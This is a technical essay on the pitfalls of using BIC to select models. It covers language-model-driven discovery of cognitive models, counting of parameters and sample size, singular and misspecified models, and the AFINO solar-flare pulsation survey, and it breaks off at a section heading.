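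DisCo uses two filters in its search. The Validator rejects code whose predictions depend on random draws, on future data or on the choice being predicted. The Cleaner finds parameters that nearly duplicate others or barely differ between people, and prompts the language model to remove or merge them. When Kwon and colleagues switched both off in one planning experiment, the average BIC improved from 221 to 158, and one run reached 37. Some candidates in that condition used the participant's actual choice to compute the probability of that choice. Such a model can get a good BIC because it fits the data well and BIC has no penalty for this error.

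A language model can also make mistakes when it writes the likelihood. In GeCCo, the generated code computes the likelihood, and Kwon and colleagues found errors in some final models, including choice probabilities that did not sum to one. In their comparison, only three of five GeCCo runs per task ended with a valid model. In DisCo, the language model supplies only the choice probabilities, and fixed code computes the likelihood from them.

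An automated pipeline can keep several models instead of picking one. The pipeline in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) keeps a pool of models, weights each by its marginal likelihood, and averages their predictions. It estimates the marginal likelihood by sampling or with BIC. It prompts a language model for new candidates only when the current best model predicts the data badly.

### BIC on held-out trials

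The cognitive-modelling papers use "held-out" for scores calculated in different ways. GeCCo withholds the scoring data from the language model but refits every parameter to them. BIC's penalty suits that calculation because the parameter estimates and the likelihood come from the same observations. The score measures how well a model's structure transfers to new people, not how well fitted parameters predict new choices.

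DisCo estimates the parameters on the first half of a participant's trials, fixes them, and computes BIC on the second half. The derivation of BIC does not cover this case, because the penalty of ln n per parameter comes from averaging the likelihood around its peak for the same n observations. With halves of equal size, each useless parameter already raises −2 ln L on the second half by about 1 on average, the same loss on new data that AIC allows for. BIC then adds a further ln 50, or 3.9, per parameter in a task with 50 held-out trials.

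A Bayesian correction for this design is much smaller than BIC's penalty. It uses the probability of the second half of the data given the first, averaged over the parameter values that the first half supports. For large halves of equal size, this averaged score is better than the fixed-parameter score by about 1 − ln 2, or 0.3, per parameter on the −2 ln L scale. The correction therefore slightly favours larger models, whereas BIC's penalty strongly favours smaller ones, so Raftery's scale does not apply to differences between DisCo's scores.

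Refitting parameters instead of fixing them can reverse a ranking of models. Kwon and colleagues scored the same final models both ways on a memory task where participants judged whether they had seen a word before. The baseline is a standard two-parameter model of recognition.

| Model | Fitted on first half, scored on second | Fitted and scored on all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.8 | 83.5 |
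| DisCo | 56.0 | 89.9 |
| GeCCo | 837.9 | 76.9 |

Scores can be compared only within a column because the columns use different numbers of trials. DisCo is best and GeCCo worst in the first column, and the order is reversed in the second. Guessing at random on 50 yes-or-no trials would score 69, so GeCCo's models did far worse than chance on the second half of the trials. These models adjusted to each participant's earlier responses, which described the fitted trials well but failed on later ones. A report should therefore state which data were used to fit the parameters and which to compute the score.

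Xie and colleagues do not state whether they refitted the parameters on their ten held-out trials. If they fixed the parameters, the penalty has the same problem as DisCo's. If they refitted them, a three-parameter model had fewer than four observations per parameter, which is below the level that worried Kass and Raftery. Ten binary choices are also too few for BIC to distinguish models well. Random guessing scores 13.9, and a six-parameter model that predicted every choice perfectly would score 13.8.

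### Ten searches and one reported result

A language model's proposals vary between runs, so researchers often repeat the whole search. Xie and colleagues ran it ten times for each of 72 participants, on the same data splits, and reported the model with the lowest BIC. They used the same ten trials to choose the winner and to score it, so those trials were no longer held out in the usual sense. If the scores of ten independent runs follow a normal distribution, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run.

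In DisCo, Kwon and colleagues ran five searches for a planning model from a minimal starting point. The average BIC was 240.5, with a range from 229.4 to 249.4. Only the random seed differed between runs, yet the best run scored 11 points better than the average. Kwon and colleagues reported both the mean and the range, and computed the scores on participants whose data the search had not used.

Xie and colleagues used the best of ten runs in both conditions, with and without transcripts, so part of the bias cancels. BIC was lower with transcripts for 59.7% of participants, and the average difference was statistically significant. However, taking the best of ten favors the condition whose runs vary more, so transcripts might have produced better models on average or only more varied ones. Choosing the best run on some trials and scoring it on others would help separate these explanations,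 but each participant had only 19 trials.

The same problem affects their finding that 69.4% of participants moved to a different family of models when the transcripts were added. They do not report how often two repeats of the same condition would give different families, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the transcripts.

### Decisions left to software

Any improvement in the score, even one smaller than 10, is enough for these searches to move to a new model. A threshold applies only if the user sets one for the final comparison.

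Software can also write the description of the winning model, and the description can be wrong. In the best learning model that DisCo found starting from the standard baseline, the language model's code comment calls the model "Risk-Sensitive". That name describes the baseline, which learns at different rates from good and bad surprises. The search replaced those two rates with one, so the name doesn't fit the new model.

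| Decision | Fixed list | Stepwise search | Automatic Statistician | Language model writes code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | The user's, or a language model's selection in Elhuyar | Software's, within the user's variables and limits | Software's, within the grammar | Language model's, guided by the prompt and feedback |
| Likelihood | The user's | The package's standard form | Gaussian process | Generated code in GeCCo, fixed code in DisCo |
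| n | Rows left after the software drops missing values | The same, or the series length after differencing in auto.arima | Number of observations | Trials in the part of the data that the software scores |
| Stopping point | End of the list | No neighbouring model scores better | BIC stops improving, or a set depth | A set number of rounds or candidates |
| Threshold | Any lead, unless the user sets one | Any improvement | Any improvement | Any improvement |
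| Wording | The user's, or a language model's in Elhuyar | Printed summary of the winner | Names of the kernels in the winning formula | Parameter names and comments from the language model |

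## Counting parameters and observations correctly

BIC's penalty, k ln n, assumes that each new observation adds about as much information as the last about each of the k parameters. In practice, n is usually the number of rows in a file and k the number of estimates. An error in ln n shifts the BIC difference between two models by that error times the number of added parameters, and miscounting one parameter shifts it by ln n.

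### Repeated measurements

Suppose 40 people each complete 100 trials, and adding two parameters to a model gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 18. If n is the number of people, the penalty is 2 ln 40, or 7.4, and the BIC difference is 10.6 (a Bayes factor of about 200), which passes a threshold of 10. If n is the total number of trials, the penalty is 2 ln 4,000, or 16.6, and the difference is 1.4 (a Bayes factor of about 2), which is weak evidence on Raftery's scale.

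Statistical packages differ in which sample size they use for BIC. According to *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021), the R packages nlme and lme4 and the MIXED procedure in SPSS use the total number of observations, while Monolix, saemix and SAS's NLMIXED procedure use the number of subjects. The choice can even change within one program. Jones (2011), in *Bayesian information criterion for longitudinal and clustered data*, reported that SAS's MIXED procedure used the number of observations for models with independent errors, but the number of subjects for models with a random effect, meaning a deviation specific to each person. Under that rule, with 4,000 observations from 40 people, giving each person their own baseline in a five-parameter model would cut the penalty from 5 ln 4,000 (41.5) to 6 ln 40 (22.1), so BIC would favor the larger model by 19 points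 even if it fit no better.

Jones proposed an effective sample size that lies between the two counts. For m people with n trials each, and a correlation ρ between any two trials from the same person, it is

nₑ = mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, even a modest correlation brings nₑ much closer to the number of people than to the number of trials.

| Correlation between a person's trials | Effective sample size | BIC difference |
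|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2,010 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 367 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 40 | 10.6 |

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies the same formula to 600 short segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 recordings, with a correlation ρ of 0.6, and finds that they are worth about 48 independent observations. Because ρ is rarely known precisely, the guide advises treating the number of clusters as the main sample size when a model has to work on new subjects. This is cautious for validation, but in BIC a smaller n lowers the penalty and makes selecting the larger model more likely.

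The effective sample size, nₑ, also matters when converting a p-value into a Bayes factor. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, show that under a unit-information prior the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is about 3p√nₑ when p is below 0.10. A p-value of 0.001 therefore gives a Bayes factor of about 53 in favour of an effect if nₑ is 40, but only about 5 if nₑ is 4,000. On 704 published t-tests, a version of this approximation differed from a standard Bayes factor by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples.

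### One dataset, several sample sizes

Jones's formula measures the information about the overall mean, but the effective sample size can differ for other parameters. Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat (2014), in *A note on BIC in mixed-effects models*, argued that no simple definition of sample size is meaningful for models with random effects. Cho, Wu and Naveiras (2022), in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion*, worked out how fast the information about each parameter grows and replaced BIC's k ln n penalty with two terms.

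- The penalty is the log of the number of clusters for effects of cluster-level variables, for average effects that vary between clusters, and for the variances and covariances of the random effects.
- It is the log of the total number of observations for effects that vary within clusters but are the same in every cluster, and for the residual variance.

In the example, suppose each person already has their own baseline. The answer then depends on what the two new parameters are.

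| Added parameters | Change in penalty | BIC difference |
|---|---|---|
| Age and years of schooling | 2 ln 40 = 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Age and the difficulty of the trial | ln 40 + ln 4,000 = 12.0 | 6.0 |
| The difficulty and duration of the trial | 2 ln 4,000 = 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Variance of the difficulty effect between people, and its covariance with the baseline | 3 ln 40 − ln 4,000 = 2.8 | 15.2 |

The last row assumes trial difficulty was already in the model. Once its effect varies between people, the precision of the average effect depends on the number of people (40) rather than the number of trials (4,000), so the penalty on that existing parameter also falls. The formula in *An iterative algorithm for joint covariate and random effect selection* (2016) penalises only the covariance parameters when comparing random effects, so it omits this adjustment and would give 10.6.

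Cho and colleagues also found that the correct penalty depends on the true parameter values. If the effect of difficulty does not vary between people, information about the unnecessary variance accumulates much faster. Their formula then gives an extra penalty of 21.2 instead of 2.8 in the last row, and the BIC difference becomes −3.2. If the variance is close to zero, the penalty is somewhere between those two values. An analyst comparing these models does not know which case applies, because the comparison is meant to determine whether the effect varies.

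None of these corrections helps if the model leaves out the dependence. Suppose a pipeline treats the 600 brain segments as independent and tests a variable that describes the whole recording, such as the patient's age. If age is irrelevant, the likelihood-ratio statistic should average 1, but the correlation raises that average to about 12. BIC would then favor including about one irrelevant variable in four by more than 10 points, even with the penalty at ln 600. Modeling the correlation in the likelihood fixes this.

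### Time series and sampling rates

Jones also gives a formula for series in which the correlation fades with time. If neighbouring trials in the example have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, nₑ is 1,360 and the BIC difference is 3.6. This nₑ is again the sample size for a mean. For the coefficients of an autoregressive model, which describes the dependence explicitly, information does grow in proportion to the length of the series.

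Collecting more data points does not always help. Utkarsh and Abrams (2025), in *Information Criteria Fail for Dynamical Systems*, simulated a quantity that starts at 1 and decays exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, with measurement noise of standard deviation 2.5. They took 2,000 measurements at each of several sampling rates and compared the true decay model with a model of pure noise. AIC favored the noise model below about five samples per unit of time, because most measurements came after the quantity had decayed almost to zero. It also favored the noise model at very high rates, because all 2,000 measurements fell within a period too short to show any decay. Their formula gives about 516 samples per unit of time as the threshold for this second failure, although their figure's caption gives 2,000.

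Their supplement shows the same pattern with BIC. The decay model has two extra parameters, which add a penalty of 2 ln 2,000, or 15.2, compared with 4 under AIC. Their expression for signal strength implies that the decay model has the lower BIC on average only between about 26 and 137 samples per unit of time. Even at the best sampling rate, its average advantage is below 10, so a pipeline that required a difference of 10 would usually miss a real decay.

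The more direct explanation for these failures is that many of the measurements carried little information. Utkarsh and Abrams attribute the failures to correlated observations, but the noise in their simulation was independent. At a low sampling rate, measuring for ten times as long adds almost no information about the decay but raises the penalty by 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. By contrast, if the observation period is fixed, sampling an oscillation more often makes it easier to detect, as long as the noise stays independent at high rates.

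### Counts, cells and resampled rows

In some problems it is unclear what counts as an observation. Multiple-systems estimation, for example, estimates the size of a hidden population, such as victims of human trafficking, from the overlap between lists kept by police, charities and other bodies. The data are a table of how many people appear on each combination of lists, and the estimated number of people on no list depends on the chosen model. Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023), in *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection*, note that n could be the number of people observed or the number of cells in the table, and see "no strong argument of principle" for either. They use the number of people because it is standard in the field.

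With five lists, the table has 31 cells and the candidate set has 6,893 models. If the lists contain 2,500 people, the BIC penalty per parameter is 7.8 when the sample size is the number of people and 3.4 when it is the number of cells. A model with two extra parameters and a likelihood-ratio statistic of 18 would beat the simpler model by 2.4 BIC points when counting people and by 11.1 when counting cells.

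Resampling creates a similar problem. Some pipelines check the stability of the selected model by rerunning the search on bootstrap samples, which draw n rows at random with replacement and so contain duplicates. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025), a study of software that infers causal graphs, calculates that such a sample has an effective size of about n/2. In its tests of two unrelated variables on bootstrap samples, the p-values had the correct distribution only when computed with the effective size. The study's correction is roughly equivalent to doubling the BIC penalty.

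### Singular models

Errors in k can come from the convention used to count parameters. Utkarsh and Abrams also simulated many decaying quantities at once. Adding more quantities made the true model easier to find when they all shared a known starting value. But when each had its own fitted starting value, k grew with the number of quantities, and the noise model was selected almost every time in large systems.

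A deeper problem arises when the number of parameters does not measure a model's flexibility. A model is singular if different parameter values can give exactly the same distribution, or if the determinant of its information matrix is zero at some parameter values. Three common examples are:

- a peak in a spectrum, whose location has no meaning when its height is zero;
- a change point, whose date has no meaning when the averages before and after it are equal;
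- a mixture of groups, in which a group's mean has no meaning when its share of the population is zero.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) ran into a problem with counting parameters in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, when they looked for waste heat from alien technology in 129 galaxies. Their model adds two parameters, the fraction of starlight that the technology captures and the technology's temperature. When the fraction is zero, the data cannot constrain the temperature.

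The Laplace approximation fails when a spectrum has no real peak, because the likelihood is then almost flat along the location parameter and has no single sharp maximum. The determinant |I| is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so ln|A| is no longer close to k ln n plus a constant. As data accumulate, the range of plausible heights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but every location remains possible. The correct penalty for height and location together is therefore ln n, half of what BIC applies.

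The free location also has an opposite effect, because the software picks the place where noise most resembles a peak. With 50 separate places to look, the median likelihood-ratio statistic on pure noise is about 6, compared with 1.4 for two ordinary parameters.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2013) replaces k/2 in the penalty term of the log marginal likelihood with a number λ, which is at most k/2 and depends on the model and the true distribution. Because λ is hard to calculate, Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, estimates the whole log marginal likelihood by simulation.

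1. Choose an explicit prior for the parameters.
2. Raise the likelihood to the power 1/ln n, which is 0.22 for 100 observations, and draw samples from the resulting flattened posterior distribution.
3. Average −ln L over the samples, and double the result to put it on the scale of BIC.

When the likelihood is raised to the power 1/ln n, the posterior average of −ln L exceeds its minimum by about λ ln n, the required penalty. In a regular model λ is k/2, so doubled WBIC agrees with BIC in its leading terms. WBIC needs a full sampling run for every candidate model, and the sampler must explore the likelihood ridge properly.

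In *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, Drton and Plummer (2017) kept the maximised likelihood but averaged over the possible penalties. Their criterion weights the penalty that applies under each simpler model by that model's probability given the data. Because the weights and scores depend on each other, the method solves a quadratic equation for each model, starting with the smallest. Suppose adding a peak gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 12 with 100 observations. BIC's penalty of 9.2 leaves a difference of 2.8 in favour of the peak, while the penalty for the no-peak case, 4.6, would leave 7.4. With even prior odds, singular BIC gives 4.2. The method needs no sampling, but someone must have worked out λ, or a bound on it, for that type of model.

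### Order constraints

Counting parameters also fails when a theory specifies the order of effects. In *BIC extensions for order-constrained model selection* (2018), Mulder and Raftery consider the prediction that social class, education and income all have positive effects on attitudes to immigrants, with class having the largest effect and income the smallest. This model has as many free parameters as one that places no constraints on the three effects. If the estimates fit the prediction, the two models have the same BIC, even though the constrained model's prediction is much riskier.

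Their correction starts from the BIC of the unconstrained model, subtracts 2 ln P(order given the data) and adds 2 ln P(order under the prior). The prior is centred on zero for all the effects, so it favours no order. If the three effects are independent and equally uncertain under the prior, the predicted pattern has a prior probability of 1 in 48. Data that strongly support that pattern therefore lower its BIC by up to 2 ln 48, or 7.7.

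BIC's usual implied prior is centred at the estimates, so it cannot reward a model for correctly predicting the order of the parameters. When the estimates clearly follow the predicted order, that order is almost certain under both the prior and the posterior, and the two terms cancel. In Mulder and Raftery's simulations, the corrected criterion chose the wrong model considerably less often than ordinary BIC when the predicted order was true, and slightly more often when there was no effect.

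### Scores that are not comparable

Even with the right k and n, two BIC values can be compared only if both models assign a probability to the same data. Automated pipelines most often violate this when values are missing. Suppose a useless predictor is missing for five of the 100 observations from the first section. Software that drops those rows without warning fits the model with that predictor to 95 observations, and losing five terms lowers −2 ln L by about 15. Even after the penalty for the extra parameter, that model's BIC is about 11 lower, so the pipeline selects it. The pipeline should drop incomplete rows before fitting any candidate.

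The outcome must also be on the same scale in every model compared. A model of ln y and a model of y give densities in different units, so the analyst has to add 2 Σ ln y to the first model's −2 ln L before comparing them. For 100 outcomes with a typical value of 50, omitting this correction makes the logarithmic model's BIC about 780 too low.

Some programs leave constants out of the likelihood, which is harmless only if every candidate leaves out the same ones. Omitting the factorial term from a Poisson likelihood lowers −2 ln L by about 30 for a single count of 10. Jones also warns about restricted maximum likelihood, the default in SAS's MIXED procedure. This method calculates the likelihood after removing the fixed effects (the average effects shared by everyone), so the resulting BIC scores are comparable only between models with the same fixed effects.

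Ronayne and colleagues ran into this problem with two programs for modelling the light of galaxies. One converts each spectrum into about 440 artificial brightness measurements, and the other uses the spectrum at its original length. Since n differed, they did not compare BIC values across programs. For one object, the stars-only model had a BIC of 1,120 in the first program and 2,060 in the second, but this difference can't be used to judge which program describes the object better.

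### Fits that stop short of the maximum

BIC also requires the maximum likelihood, but complicated models often have several local peaks, and an optimiser can stop at the wrong one. This can be checked automatically when models are nested. The larger model's maximum likelihood cannot be lower than the smaller model's, so the smaller model's BIC can be lower by at most ln n per omitted parameter. A bigger gap means the optimiser missed the larger model's maximum.

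Curtis and colleagues used this check for failed fits in their search for waste heat. They had 24 brightness measurements, and the waste-heat model had two extra parameters, so the model without waste heat could lead in BIC by at most 2 ln 24, or 6.4. A larger lead meant a fit had failed. They allowed a small margin because their captured fraction could not reach zero.

The check works in only one direction. In this invented example, the correct values of −2 ln L are 30 without waste heat and 28 with it, and a failed fit stops at 45.

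| Fits | −2 ln L without waste heat | −2 ln L with waste heat | BIC difference in favour of waste heat | Nested check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 30 | 28 | −4.4 | Passes |
| Larger model fails | 30 | 45 | −21.4 | Fails |
| Smaller model fails | 45 | 28 | 10.6 | Passes |

In the last row, a stalled optimiser produced "very strong" evidence for alien technology without breaking any rule. Curtis and colleagues guarded against this by also starting each model's fit from the other's best estimates, so that neither could stay stuck at a point the other had escaped. They restarted the optimiser until a round improved the fit by less than 0.05, and no real galaxy favoured waste heat. A pipeline can apply the same procedure to every pair of nested models.

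1. Refit the larger model from the smaller model's estimates, with the extra parameters at the values that the smaller model fixes. This guarantees that it fits at least as well.
2. Refit the smaller model from the larger model's estimates, without the extra parameters.
3. Repeat until neither likelihood improves, and only then compute BIC.

Readers can also apply the check to published scores. Ronayne and colleagues fitted one model in which the active nucleus supplied 50% to 90% of the light at a reference wavelength, and a composite model in which it supplied 10% to 90%. The composite model includes the first model's whole range, so its best fit should be at least as good. But its BIC was 150 higher for one object and 34 higher for another, fitted with the other program. Both differences exceed the threshold of 10. Unless the fits also differed in other settings, at least those two composite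 fits did not reach the maximum likelihood.

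## Strong preferences among wrong models

A pipeline can count parameters and observations correctly, find the maximum likelihood for every model, and still report a strong preference for a model that describes the data badly. BIC only ranks the candidates against each other. If all of them are misspecified, meaning that none contains the process that generated the data, one can still lead the rest by far more than 10 BIC points.

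### What a BIC difference leaves out

In a large sample, a model's −2 ln L is roughly 2n times the sum of the true distribution's entropy and the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution. The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are and is the same for every candidate. The divergence is the average amount per observation by which the model's log-likelihood falls short of the true distribution's. Subtracting one BIC from another cancels the entropy and leaves the gap between the two divergences. A large difference therefore shows that one candidate is closer to the truth than the other, but not that either is close to it.

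Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and compares two models, one that gives heads a probability of 0.425 and one that gives it 0.575. Neither model has a free parameter, so BIC is −2 ln L and the Bayes factor it implies is exact. Both models score about 14,090. A fair-coin model would score 13,863, about 228 points better, but it is not in the candidate set, and the user cannot tell from a score of 14,090 that it is missing.

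### Two equally wrong models

Each head adds ln(0.575/0.425), or 0.302, to the log-likelihood difference in favour of the second model, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the surplus of heads over tails averages zero with a standard deviation of 100, so the BIC difference has a standard deviation of about 60. A nearly balanced result of 5,009 heads and 4,991 tails gives the second model a BIC lead of 10.9, which Raftery's scale classes as very strong evidence for a coin that favours heads.

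The same thing happens with any two non-nested models that have equal numbers of parameters and are equally far from the truth.

1. Set each model's parameters to the values that bring it closest to the truth, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two log-likelihoods of observation i.
2. The models are equally far from the truth, so dᵢ averages zero. Call its standard deviation s.
3. With independent observations, the sum of n such terms also averages zero and has a standard deviation of s√n. Estimating the parameters adds terms that do not grow with n.
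4. The penalties cancel, so the BIC difference is about twice the sum, with a standard deviation of 2s√n.

The coin has an s of about 0.3, which gives these figures:

| Observations | Standard deviation of the BIC difference | Median lead of the winner | Samples in which one model leads by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 13 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 40 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 190 | 128 | 96% |

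BIC selects each model half the time. More data makes the preference stronger but no more reliable. No fixed threshold solves this, because limiting strong preferences to 5% of samples would require a threshold of about 118 with 10,000 observations and about 1,180 with a million. Unequal numbers of parameters change little, since the penalty for two extra parameters at n = 10,000 is 18, less than a third of the standard deviation of the BIC difference.

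Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave similarly until the sample is very large. Suppose one model is better by 0.001 in average log-likelihood per observation, with s still at 0.3. Its expected BIC lead is 0.002n, which eventually exceeds the standard deviation of 0.6√n. With 10,000 observations, however, the expected lead is only 20 and the standard deviation is 60, so BIC favors the worse model by more than 10 in 31% of samples. That share is still 13% with 100,000 observations and becomes negligible only at around a million.

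Nested models mostly avoid this problem. If the smaller model is as close to the truth as the larger one, the best version of the larger model is normally the smaller model itself. Every dᵢ is then zero, and the larger model's lead does not grow with n. In this respect, deciding whether to keep one regression variable is safer than choosing between two unrelated theories.

### Model probabilities that change with the sample

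Evolutionary biologists encountered this problem with phylogenetic trees, which are hypotheses about the order in which species split from common ancestors. Software compares the trees by the probability that each gives to aligned DNA sequences. Fully branching trees of the same species have equal numbers of branch lengths, so their BIC penalties cancel. An alignment can supply thousands of sites as observations. Yang (2008), in *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, noted that Bayesian analyses often give high probabilities to clearly wrong trees. Yang attributed this mainly to large datasets and to how Bayesian selection behaves when several models of the same dimension are nearly equally wrong, including its sensitivity to the prior.

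Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, tested two published analyses by resampling their data. The first concerned the Smets–Wouters model, a standard tool of macroeconomic policy that describes seven economic time series. Smets and Wouters had compared a base version with eight variants that fix some of its parameters, and one variant, M3, had received a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, resampling the series in blocks to preserve its dependence over time. In 35% of the samples, one model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five. Each variant is a special case of the base model, but the variants need not be special cases of one another, so they can compete as the two coin models did.

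The second analysis used brain scans of people listening to speech to determine which of three regions receives the sound first. The published probability for a region in the left posterior temporal lobe was 1.00. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects 10,000 times. Most samples gave very strong evidence for the same region, a noticeable minority gave very strong evidence for a different one, and few fell in between. Duplicated data can make a bootstrap overstate instability, but changing a few subjects should not reverse a probability of 1.00.

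To explain such reversals, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions that assume the same known noise variance. With a weak prior, it is approximately

Var(ln B) = rD + ½r²F

where r is the true noise variance divided by the variance that the models assume. D is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' best predictions, in units of the assumed variance, and F is the number of parameters that the models do not share.

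D usually has the largest influence because it grows with the sample size. If the predictions differ by 0.3 noise standard deviations at each of 10,000 observations, D is 900. The log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of 30, which is 60 on the BIC scale, as in the coin example. If each model also has five predictors that the other lacks, F adds only 5 to the variance. If the models assume half the true noise variance, r and D both double, which raises the standard deviation on the BIC scale to 120. The formula assumes known variances, but in numerical experiments the same three factors mattered when the variances were unknown and different.

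These results are evidence against the common practice of comparing a handful of very different models to cover the main possibilities. This makes D large, so overconfidence is more likely than with a dense set of overlapping models, as in variable selection.

### AFINO's search for pulsations in solar flares

AFINO (Automated Flare Inference of Oscillations), the flare program mentioned earlier, applies a threshold of 10 to hundreds of datasets. A solar flare is a burst of radiation from the Sun, and its brightness sometimes seems to pulse at intervals of seconds to minutes. Physicists want to know how common these pulsations are because they may reveal how flares release energy.

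Inglis, Ireland and Dominique (2014), in *Quasi-Periodic Pulsations in Solar and Stellar Flares*, developed the approach on a small selection of flares. They used BIC to compare a model with an oscillation to one without. They warned that "both models may be poor fits to the observed data", so they also simulated data from the preferred model to check whether it could produce spectra like the observed one. Earlier work had treated the events they re-examined as pulsating, but only one needed an oscillation.

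Simulation was too slow for a large survey, so *A Large-Scale Search for Evidence of Quasi-Periodic Pulsations in Solar Flares* (Inglis, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with a quicker test at the end of an automated procedure.

1. Normalise the brightness series by its mean, and taper both ends to zero.
2. Compute the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. A series of N measurements gives N/2 frequencies, and AFINO uses N/2 as n.
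3. Fit three models to the spectrum by maximum likelihood, each from 20 random starting points. The first is a power law that falls with frequency to a constant noise floor (three parameters). The second adds a bump at one frequency to represent a pulsation (six parameters). The third is a power law whose slope changes at some frequency (five parameters).
4. Select a model if its BIC is more than 10 below both of the others. If that model is the one with the bump, report a pulsation.
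5. Test the selected model's goodness of fit, and withdraw the verdict unless the p-value exceeds 0.01.

The survey covered 675 of the stronger flares that the GOES-15 satellite observed between 2011 and 2015.

| Verdict | Flares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a bump (pulsation) | 202 | 30% |
| Broken power law | 110 | 16% |
| Plain power law | 7 | 1% |
| Unresolved | 356 | 53% |

The seven flares in the third row do not mean that plain spectra are rare. The plain power law is a special case of the broken one, so its BIC lead can be at most 2 ln n, where n is the number of frequencies. The survey accepted series as short as 200 measurements, which give 100 frequencies and a maximum lead of 9.2. The plain model therefore could not lead by 10 in the shortest flares.

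In 72 of the unresolved flares, the best-scoring model failed the goodness-of-fit gate, so a pipeline without it would have put a model that did not describe the spectrum in first place.

A second satellite, Fermi, observed 261 of the same flares at higher X-ray energies. AFINO reported pulsations in only 21 of them. Seven flares qualified in both datasets, compared with 80 in the GOES data alone. The Fermi data are noisier and come partly from different plasma, so the disagreement does not refute the GOES detections. When the bump model scored best in both datasets, even by a small margin, the two periods usually agreed, which supports a physical origin for the pulsations in those flares.

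Hayes, Inglis and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Study of GOES X-ray Quasi-Periodic Pulsations in Solar Flares*, extended the survey to 5,519 flares. AFINO flagged pulsations in 46% of flares in the strongest class, 29% in the middle class and 7% in the weakest. Hayes and colleagues explained that the method looks for a stationary signal, one with a constant period that lasts for much of the flare.

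### A blind test with almost no false alarms

*A blueprint of state-of-the-art techniques for detecting quasi-periodic pulsations* (Broomhall, Davenport and colleagues, 2019) compares AFINO with other detection methods. One researcher simulated flares with and without pulsations, and the others tried to detect the pulsations. The first round was fully blind, and 72 of its 101 flares contained a simulated pulsation. AFINO flagged 18 of these 72 and estimated the period to within three time units of the true value in 17.

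The first round had too few flares without pulsations to measure false alarms, so Broomhall and colleagues ran a second. By then the analysts knew how the simulations worked, but not which flares contained a signal. AFINO produced no false alarms in the 60 flares without pulsations, whereas one rival method produced 29. It detected pulsations in eight of the 40 flares that had them, with an accurate period in seven. These counts include any lead over both other models, not only leads above 10. No false alarms in 60 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. However, AFINO missed about three-quarters of the real signals in the first round and four-fifths in the second.

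One analyst also ran a "relaxed" version in the first round, which left out the broken power law. It required a BIC lead of 10 but made 14 claims that the full version did not, including two false detections and two with the wrong period. A bump can beat a plain power law by 10 just because the spectrum bends. A strict threshold with a poor candidate set gave worse results than a lenient threshold with a better one.

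The simulations were favourable to AFINO because their background noise had the same strength throughout each series, whereas a real flare fades to almost nothing.

### How quiet data inflate the lead

AFINO's likelihood treats the power at each frequency as an independent draw from an exponential distribution around the model's curve. In *Pitfalls of periodograms*, Hübner, Huppenkothen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the frequencies are independent only if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time). If a pulsation and the noise around it occupy only part of the series, the quiet rest adds frequencies to the spectrum without adding information. The added values lie on a smooth curve through the old ones, but the likelihood counts them as new evidence.

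They called this the non-stationarity bias. Their simplest case pads a series with zeros to x times its original length. Since there are x times as many frequencies and the new ones nearly repeat the old, the likelihood-ratio statistic is about x times larger. For a model with Δk extra parameters, their formula amounts to

new lead = x × (old lead + Δk ln n) − Δk ln(xn)

Suppose the pulsation model has three extra parameters and leads by 10 in BIC with 100 frequencies. Padding the series to five times its length changes that lead.

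1. The original penalty is 3 ln 100, or 13.8, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 23.8.
2. Padding multiplies the statistic by five, to 119.1.
3. The penalty rises only to 3 ln 500, or 18.6.
4. The new lead is 100.4.

The bias enters through the likelihood, so correcting n would not remove it. With n restored to 100, the lead would be 105. The threshold of 10 offers little protection. After fivefold padding, any original statistic above 5.7 gives a lead of more than 10, but before padding, a statistic of 5.7 would have left the pulsation model about 8 points behind. Noise alone gave a statistic of about that size in the earlier example of a search for a spectral peak.

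Real observations contain background noise instead of zeros, so the effect of a longer window depends on what dominates at the pulsation's frequency. If the flare's own slow variation dominates, adding quiet background still inflates the pulsation model's lead, up to a point. If background noise already dominates, adding more of it dilutes the signal and lowers the lead. Hübner and colleagues confirmed both effects in simulations. In one, the pulsation lasted 20 seconds on the tail of a flare. The evidence for it grew sharply until the window was three times as long as the pulsation and reached the flare's peak. Once the window was more than seven times as long, the pulsation became undetectable.

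An analyst who includes the whole flare to avoid cherry-picking may therefore overstate the evidence without realising it.

### The flare that AFINO ranked highest

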